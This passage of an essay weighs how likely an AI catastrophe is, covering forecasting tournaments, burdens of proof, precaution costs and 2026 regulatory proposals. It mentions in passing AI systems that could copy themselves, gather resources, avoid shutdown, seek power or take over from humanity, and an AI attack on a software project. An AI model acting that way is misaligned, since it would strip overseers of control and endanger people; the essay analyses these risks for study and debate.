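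All 11 disasters since 1500 in the study were wars, famines or epidemics, and no technological accident came close in scale. Steinhardt infers that being a new technology doesn't by itself put AI far above the base rate, so he asks what AI has in common with the things that did kill people on a large scale. They were mostly natural events that affected whole regions, organisms that multiplied among victims with no defences, and groups of people who coordinated to take land or power. AI can copy itself, and people could probably train it to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can.

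This is a better way to choose a reference class than picking a label such as "invention", because it is based on how the harm came about. Steinhardt also applies it to other species. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammals died out, compared with about 4% at the usual rate. Human hunting was probably the main cause outside Eurasia and the islands, though a changing climate contributed. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce, but humans could switch to other food.

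These extinctions provide many more cases than Alexander's dozen, and researchers know more about what caused them. They still don't settle the question, because Steinhardt could find no good data on whether more intelligent species tend to drive less intelligent ones to extinction, and because the 34% counts only deaths. Chimpanzees survived, but they now depend on people to leave their forests standing. If humans lost control to the same degree, that would be a catastrophe as defined here.

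Steinhardt ends by estimating that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Two-thirds of the resulting 15% therefore comes from his own judgment about AI. He learned from history which features to look for, but not how much risk each one adds.

### Which status quo?

The presumption that things will go on as before can mean that little will change, or only that there will be no catastrophe. The first claim is hard to defend, and even Cowen expects great upheaval, though without disaster. A record of quiet centuries is stronger evidence that the quiet will continue than that upheaval will not end in disaster.

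Suppose two people have drifted down an unfamiliar river in a canoe for six hours, covering a mile every twenty minutes. One says they will probably stay afloat, because they always have. By the same reasoning, they will probably keep drifting, and if there is a waterfall ahead, the two trends can't both continue. Six hours of calm water is little evidence about whether there is one.

People have been the most capable beings on Earth throughout recorded history, and computers have been getting more capable for decades. If computers keep improving for long enough, people will no longer be the most capable. Someone who predicts that people will stay in charge because they always have been is assuming either that AI will stop improving or that people can control something more capable than themselves. Either may be true, but the presumption that things go on as before gives no reason to expect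 one trend to continue rather than the other.

It also matters whether the risk depends on how much time passes or on how much changes. Suppose there is a 1% risk of catastrophe for every century's worth of technological change at the old pace. If AI brings five centuries' worth of change in the next 20 years, the risk for those years is about 5%. An estimate based only on the number of years would be 0.2%.

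Some historical evidence supports the sceptic. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. If disasters kept pace with growth, each decade should now have far more of them, but his data don't show such an increase. The world had nine great famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half, when technology was advancing quickly. Better farming and American military dominance probably helped, though that dominance may not last.

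Nora can therefore say that people have adapted to fast change before and will probably do so again. That is a reasonable starting point, and a stronger one than the claim that nothing will happen. Felix can answer that in every earlier case, people were more intelligent than what they were adapting to.

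## What the record of forecasters shows

Nora and Felix could stop arguing and adopt the estimates of people who are good at forecasting. Cowen did something similar in 2025 when he pointed out that most superforecasters don't support the pessimists. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually had answers within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what would happen to the price of gold. It is less clear how much their skill helps with a question about 2100.

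### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts.

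The institute offered money for accurate forecasts on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. It couldn't do this for extinction by 2100, so it asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes an experiment that supports this approach. Members of the public who tried to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward. But the experiment used questions whose answers researchers could soon check. Karger also says that the published estimates of extinction are mainly the participants' own beliefs, for which the institute offered no reward.

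The researcher Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median estimates for AI:

| Event | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
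| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The extinction question leaves out a takeover that most people survive, so the participants' credence in a catastrophe as defined here could be higher.

The AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004%. Karger infers that experts don't choose higher numbers for everything. The two groups disagreed about AI, which lacks the long record of past cases that forecasters can start from when estimating natural risks.

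Within each group, people disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the superforecasters' highest estimate of the risk of AI extinction was about 100 billion times their lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that most of the zeros for extinction risks came from superforecasters, and supposes that these meant "astronomically low". Nearly all the AI experts gave answers between about one in a thousand and near certainty.

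The medians also depend on who took part. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction by 2100. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The most worried experts, however, may have been too busy to join. Three superforecasters told Karger that they stayed away because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did join may have been unusually worried.

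### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid prizes for comments that teammates found useful. The median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among the AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, mostly because the experts became less worried, and Karger can't say whether arguments or the news caused that. The experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

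In some discussions, Karger saw people revise a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. In others, an expert would cite Toby Ord's published estimates, a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinion, and neither would change their mind. Participants later complained that they had to argue in comment threads with people they knew only by username, and that replies could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

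Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if people were carefully weighing each other's evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits the confirmation-seeking explanation. However, anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable would forecast in the same way. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which that belief about AI doesn't explain.

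Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates. Among the best fifth of superforecasters at this task, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the best five AI experts it was 0.24%. This would be a reason to trust low estimates if people who are good at this task also forecast the distant future more accurately, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

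### Twenty-two people and one question

Some critics thought the tournament had covered too many subjects for anyone to examine AI in depth. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

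The sceptics and the worried participants had eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so again a takeover that left most people alive would not count.

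By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

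The expected change is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, they would lower it only to about 0.09%, since they had expected nothing else:

> (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.09%) ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics could name findings that would make them ten times as worried, but they expected to learn almost nothing by 2030. Several such findings together might move them further, but the study considered only one at a time. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them more than theory. Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July 2026 was a demonstration of a sort, and it would be useful to ask the same 22 people what they thought of it.

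### Agreement about the next thousand years

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, with a median of 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The list of such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and extremely low human well-being.

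The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Unless the AI acted on people's behalf, this would be close to a permanent loss of control. The typical sceptic therefore expected something that might well count as a catastrophe here, but four centuries later than the typical worried participant did, which is largely why these sceptics see AI catastrophe as a "distant possibility".

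If the risk of a very bad outcome were the same every year and came to 30% over a thousand years, it would be about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' 0.12% is much lower, partly because it covers fewer outcomes and partly because they expected AI to take far longer to become powerful enough to cause such an outcome.

The researchers trace some of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants tended to start from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of humans. These are much the same reference classes that gave Nora 1% and Felix 93%. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps.

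The finding that short-term expectations explain 5% of the gap refers to a single question. No one measured the effect of starting assumptions, so the other 95% cannot be attributed to them. The evidence that these assumptions matter comes from reading what the participants wrote to each other. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats, which is another hint. They may have had a general sense that the world is fragile, although some may have expected AI to make the other dangers worse.

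### What forecasters got wrong by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
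|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the right figure is much lower, though it still favours the experts.

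Both groups overestimated progress on some other technologies. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on these two questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

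Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and probably slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Nora can use the no-change rule to defend the presumption that things go on as before, while Felix can use the trend rule, since the trend in AI is rapid improvement.

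It is hard to tell whether forecasters exaggerated harms as well. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who gave those events some probability scored worse on them than a rule that gave them none, but the probabilities may still have been right. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of them will happen. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some about nuclear weapons and deadly epidemics, and they should provide a better test.

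### From fast progress to catastrophe

AI has continued to improve quickly. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. When ARC Prize launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

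Nobody in the 2022 tournament forecast these two tests, so the results don't count as further errors, but they would have surprised anyone who assumed that AI would change slowly. A broader question from the tournament, which will be settled in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom agrees by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-range forecasts, so their accuracy could hardly differ much.

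A survey after the tournament gives a better idea of how much the prospect of faster progress should change estimates of extinction. Participants were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% for extinction through AI to 1% for extinction from any cause, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. On these figures, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 should be over four times as worried, but still only half as worried as the experts were without that assumption. The two groups also disagree about what such AI would do, and AI's scores on mathematics tests can't settle that disagreement. The surprises of the past few years are a good reason to stop presuming slow change and to raise estimates that relied on it, but they are much weaker evidence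 that progress will end in catastrophe.

More recent surveys don't suggest that the two sides are converging. The 0.88% from superforecasters that went into the 17.42% estimate is close to the 0.73% that superforecasters gave in 2022 for a similar disaster by 2050. They may not be the same people, but superforecasters as a group have apparently moved very little. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A high figure from this group is unsurprising, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom spend their careers on it.

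### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction through AI, both between the medians for superforecasters and experts. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of recruiting either group.

The researchers then went back to the same group with examples of known probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). They asked people to give their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI. The AI estimate is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

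The researchers had changed both the examples and the format, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In a further survey they removed the least likely examples, and Rodriguez and Harris report Karger saying that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. These people probably felt that extinction was very unlikely and took a number from the page to express that. Someone thinking in percentages may consider 1% or 2% very low, but either looks high beside the chance of being struck by lightning. Van Fraassen's cube factory had a similar problem, since the answer depended on the scale.

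The results of earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg also varied widely. According to *The case for reducing existential risk*, the first found a median chance of extinction within 50 years of 1 in 10 million. Three repetitions gave higher figures, up to 1 in 100.

Examples can make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and the right answer is about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check an estimate about bees against death records, but they have nothing similar for extinction, so they can't say whether the public's first or second answer was closer to the truth.

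Nobody had tried the same experiment on the superforecasters or the experts when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. A thousandfold drop would reduce the experts' 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

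People's views of how the risks compare were more stable. In both formats, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI was roughly half its median for extinction from any cause. The tournament's participants also agreed more about which risks to prioritize than about how likely they were. When the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

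## Who has to prove what

People can agree to spend a little extra on reducing AI risk without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but this is harder with bigger decisions. Suppose Felix wants companies to stop building more powerful AI until they can show that it is safe, and Nora wants them to carry on until someone shows that it is dangerous. Neither has any proof, and each thinks the other should provide it.

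Their argument involves two burdens of proof. The epistemic burden falls on whoever must give evidence before other people should accept a claim. The practical burden falls on whoever must give evidence before a government or company allows or restricts something. A criminal trial shows how the two can differ. A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be a thief should vote to acquit, because courts require far more certainty before they punish anyone. But she can still believe he is probably a thief and act on that belief outside court.

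In practice, who bears the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Courts let some guilty people go free to avoid punishing the innocent, while emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack.

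### "No evidence"

Some people mistakenly assume that a claim has a probability of zero until somebody proves it. In his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen, Alexander illustrates this with the early days of Covid-19, when people worried that the new virus from Wuhan could spread from person to person. In his satirical account, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and told everyone to relax because there was "no evidence" of such spread. When asked for evidence that the virus *couldn't* spread this way, they said they didn't need any. They opposed quarantines, and the virus spread.

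These doctors got both burdens of proof wrong. They treated a question nobody had studied as though a study had answered it. They also wanted proof before taking precautions, although a contagious virus can spread while people wait for it.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked for evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a virus spreads between people. If a study that would detect such spread 90% of the time, and never gives a false positive, finds none, her credence should fall to about 9%. If nobody has done a study, it should stay at 50%. *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty Is as Hard as Breaking Any* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2021) excerpts a post in which Alexander complains that science writers say "no evidence" both about plausible claims that nobody has checked and about claims that solid evidence has refuted.

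Even a real study that fails to find an effect may change estimates only a little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander describes forecasters on Metaculus responding to a study that failed to show that the Omicron variant was less lethal. Their consensus probability that it was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, and later rose to 80%. By the odds formula, the initial drop means they treated the study's result as about two-thirds as likely if Omicron was less lethal as if it wasn't.

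Nobody has seen superhuman AI, so the fact that it hasn't caused a catastrophe hardly changes the odds of one. The lack of proof that such AI would be safe doesn't make catastrophe certain either.

### Demands for a model and for a scenario

In April 2023, Cowen asked people who worry about AI for a paper in a refereed scientific journal, with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He wrote on Marginal Revolution (2023) that he had asked GPT-4 and many well-informed people and found nothing. He had looked at three papers, including Carlsmith's, and thought they were "not close to counting". If the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model how it would happen, and people who think the whole world is at stake should be obsessed with doing so. He invited young readers to consider what they would infer from the absence of such a paper, though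 he did not claim that it proved the people who worry about AI wrong.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case, and had another under review. But he doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish the idea that AI might seek power against people's wishes as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found the hypothesis credible would agree that investigating it was a priority, whether they thought it 10% or 90% likely.

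Cowen's request is reasonable, because building a model forces people to state their assumptions and referees find mistakes. But a model can't supply the probabilities that go into it. To use Growiec and Prettner's later economic model of doom, for instance, someone still has to estimate how likely AI is to take over. Nobody has a reliable formula for whether a government will start a war either, so people who need to know consult experts or run war games.

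The absence of such a paper was some evidence against a high risk. Suppose there was a 60% chance that nobody would have published one by 2023 if the risk was high, and a 90% chance if it was low. Someone with a 30% credence that the risk was high should then have lowered that credence to about 22%.

Other critics ask for a detailed scenario instead of a model. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks this is reasonable too. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would split and how this would cause an explosion. But Nielsen sees three obstacles to doing the same for superintelligent AI. Any route to extinction that people can already describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing warning would probably lead people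 to prevent the disaster. And anyone who thinks of a workable way to kill everybody would be wise not to publish it.

When Nielsen published the text of a talk as *Which Future?* (2026), he left out a section on viruses that could cause a pandemic, although all the information was already public. He remarks there that critics can call a warning too vague if it omits such details and irresponsible if it includes them.

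If Nielsen is right, the lack of a detailed scenario is only weak evidence of safety, because people would be unable or unwilling to provide one even if the danger were real. But it isn't evidence of danger, since someone with a groundless fear could give the same reasons for not providing one. Critics can still ask which abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe and why it would use them against people, because those questions can be answered without detailed instructions for causing one.

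### How extraordinary the claim is

People often put the burden of proof on those who warn of AI catastrophe because the claim sounds wild. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky interprets this reaction as a low prior probability. Someone who says their start-up will be the next Google, for example, has to explain how it differs from the vast number that failed to become that.

Karnofsky thought in 2021 that there was at least a 15% chance of this being the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. A sceptic can reply that if humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior for any one of them could be as low as 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 15% would take evidence that multiplied the odds by almost 18,000.

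Karnofsky answers that this century is visibly unusual. The world economy, for example, has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also cites a report that estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive using only how long people had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded yet. Since researchers began only in about 1956 and their effort is growing quickly, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on the problem. Their failure so far is therefore only weak evidence that they will keep failing, and the report's best guess was a 20% chance of success by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate, for AI that could automate scientific progress, was about two-thirds. Going from 20% to two-thirds takes evidence that multiplies the odds by only eight.

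This is a good reason not to dismiss powerful AI as science fiction, and the sceptics in the 2023 study didn't dismiss it. But the claim that such AI will cause a catastrophe needs separate evidence. Karnofsky thought there was at least an even chance that people would stop being the main force in world events soon after such AI arrived. Some of the futures he had in mind are run by digital copies of human minds, and not all of them need be catastrophes.

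### Horses and pit bulls

Some AI researchers reject the burden of proof by comparing AI with things that nobody proves safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reproduces a list of such remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected. One is that horses are far stronger than people, yet nobody worries about proving them safe. Another is that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth.

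These researchers have a point that nobody can prove something will never do harm, and a rule that demanded such proof would ban even horses. But people feel safe around horses because they have lived with them for thousands of years, and they don't worry about a black hole appearing near Earth because they know of nothing that would put one there. Neither reason applies to AI that surpasses people, because nobody has lived with it and several companies are trying to build it.

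Yann LeCun's argument, which Yampolskiy also quotes, is better because it is about AI. LeCun says evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that there is "no reason to build these drives into our AI systems". He adds that engineers would have to be both brilliant and careless enough to leave out every obvious safeguard to make a robot that would destroy everything in its path to fetch coffee. Yampolskiy replies that research suggests such drives can appear without anyone building them in. More resources, after all, help with almost any goal. LeCun may be wrong, but he has taken on the epistemic burden by giving a reason that critics can examine.

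Yampolskiy argues that AI developers, like the makers of any other product, should have to show that their AI is safe however people use it. He then admits that this is close to impossible. He compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, and says the best anyone can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". A law that set a standard no developer could meet would amount to a ban. Many places manage the danger from dogs in other ways, for instance by requiring a lead and making owners pay if their dog bites.

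### Restricting freedom and imposing risk

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor put the practical burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, some people want to stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could persuade people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

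The principle protects people from governments that use vague threats to take away real freedoms. But building AI can affect people who never agreed to it. A company's neighbours can reasonably reject its belief that the risk is negligible if its next model might kill them. The principle gives a clear answer only when an activity doesn't endanger others, and the two sides disagree about whether building AI does.

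Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986 because seals in its booster rockets failed in the cold. All seven crew members died. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of such a disaster six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay, and their managers at first agreed. One NASA official said he was appalled, another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the managers gave in.

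NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Shuttle on any flight. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, so the engineers were roughly right. In effect, the managers had required proof that a launch was dangerous when they should have required proof that it was safe.

Price accepts that AI differs from the Challenger case. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that worried them, whereas AI experts disagree about whether there is any danger. The example is also selective, since few people remember warnings that came before successful flights.

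Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. Nobody could show that the risk from superhuman AI is that low. If permission to build it required such proof, the result would be a ban, as with Yampolskiy's standard. But Price is mainly criticising commentators, such as the editors of *Nature*, who called warnings about extinction fearmongering. Taking a risk seriously is a much smaller step than halting an industry, so it requires much less evidence.

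### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule makes this exact. A precaution is worthwhile if:

> probability of catastrophe × loss the precaution would avert > cost of the precaution

Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $8,000 trillion. If testing removes 1% of the risk, its expected benefit is $80 trillion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe without testing. Testing that costs $50 billion is therefore worthwhile if that probability is above 1 in 1,600. All these figures are invented.

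| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report dangerous incidents | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.0125% |
| Outsiders test models before release | $50 billion | 1% | 0.0625% |
| Companies halt development for five years | $40 trillion | 20% | 2.5% |

Someone with a 1% credence in catastrophe should support reporting and testing but oppose the halt. If she then decides that a life is worth $10 million, every threshold falls by a factor of ten, and the halt becomes worthwhile at 0.25%. She should now support it, but her credence is still 1%, because she has learned nothing about AI. Felix therefore can't use the size of the loss, or Nora the cost of a halt, as evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

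How much risk the halt would remove (the third column) matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the halt would too, and no probability of catastrophe, however high, could make it worthwhile.

The rule fails when people multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Yampolskiy writes that if even the tiniest probability of superintelligence "is multiplied by the infinite value of the Universe", the mathematics seems to count against scepticism. But infinity multiplied by one in a trillion is the same as infinity multiplied by one half, so evidence about the probability would no longer matter. Opposite policies would also be equally valuable, since halting AI might save humanity and so might building an AI that deflects an asteroid.

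Very large finite numbers cause similar trouble. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. If his victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and under the rule the victim should pay. The stranger could then come back with a larger threat. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Nobody can reliably distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the result depends on an effectively arbitrary number.

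Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for anyone who can defend a credence of 1% or 10%. But then Felix can't rely on the stakes alone, and has to give some evidence that the probability isn't tiny before he uses the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, and that it therefore matters a great deal that nobody can support the estimate.

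### Whether waiting is safe

Making developers prove that AI is safe protects people only if waiting for the proof is reasonably safe. Nick Bostrom thinks there is no risk-free choice, as does Cowen, who denies that standing still is an option. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure.

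His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if:

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

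If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% isn't an estimate of the danger or a claim that AI is safe, and it leaves out the option of launching later. On the same assumptions, about one person in forty dies each year. If the risk at launch is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk below about 18%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. In many of them, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

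In a furious reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2*, Eliezer Yudkowsky told anyone desperate for immortality to sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival) instead of accepting a 96% chance of killing the planet. He asked how selfish and evil a person would have to be to take that gamble with their neighbours' children.

Cryonics is a fair challenge to the assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. When a reader raised it in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that hardly anyone signs up for it. He agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait longer. His calculation already includes the neighbours' children, since they are alive and would also live longer, so Yudkowsky's objection is partly about whether anyone has the right to gamble on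 their behalf.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom develops that objection. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Under his proposal, developers would have to persuade people instead of proving that AI is safe. But the proposal still treats waiting as the default, and the people who die in the meantime may not have consented to waiting.

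Bostrom's result depends heavily on his decision to count only people alive now. He told LessWrong readers that he would not argue that this is the correct view. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom also counted future generations, and valued cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so by the 2013 figures a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about six in a billion. The two papers therefore support nearly opposite conclusions about delay, even with the same estimate of the danger. Nobody could measure a change of six in a billion, so the 2013 figures also bring back the problem with tiny probabilities.

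### Proposals from 2026

Laws need a default rule for when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about an unprecedented technology will often be inconclusive, so the default may determine the outcome of many cases.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A rule like this puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the model stays off the market if the evidence is weak either way. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, much as owners are liable for their dogs. Liability might work well for a theft or a power cut, but it can't compensate anyone for extinction, because no one would be left alive.

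In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei divides the burden of proof between companies and the government. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them, but the government would have to act to block a dangerous training run. Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This fixed wait would give people time to look for problems without requiring anyone to prove that there are any, and development would continue if they found nothing conclusive.

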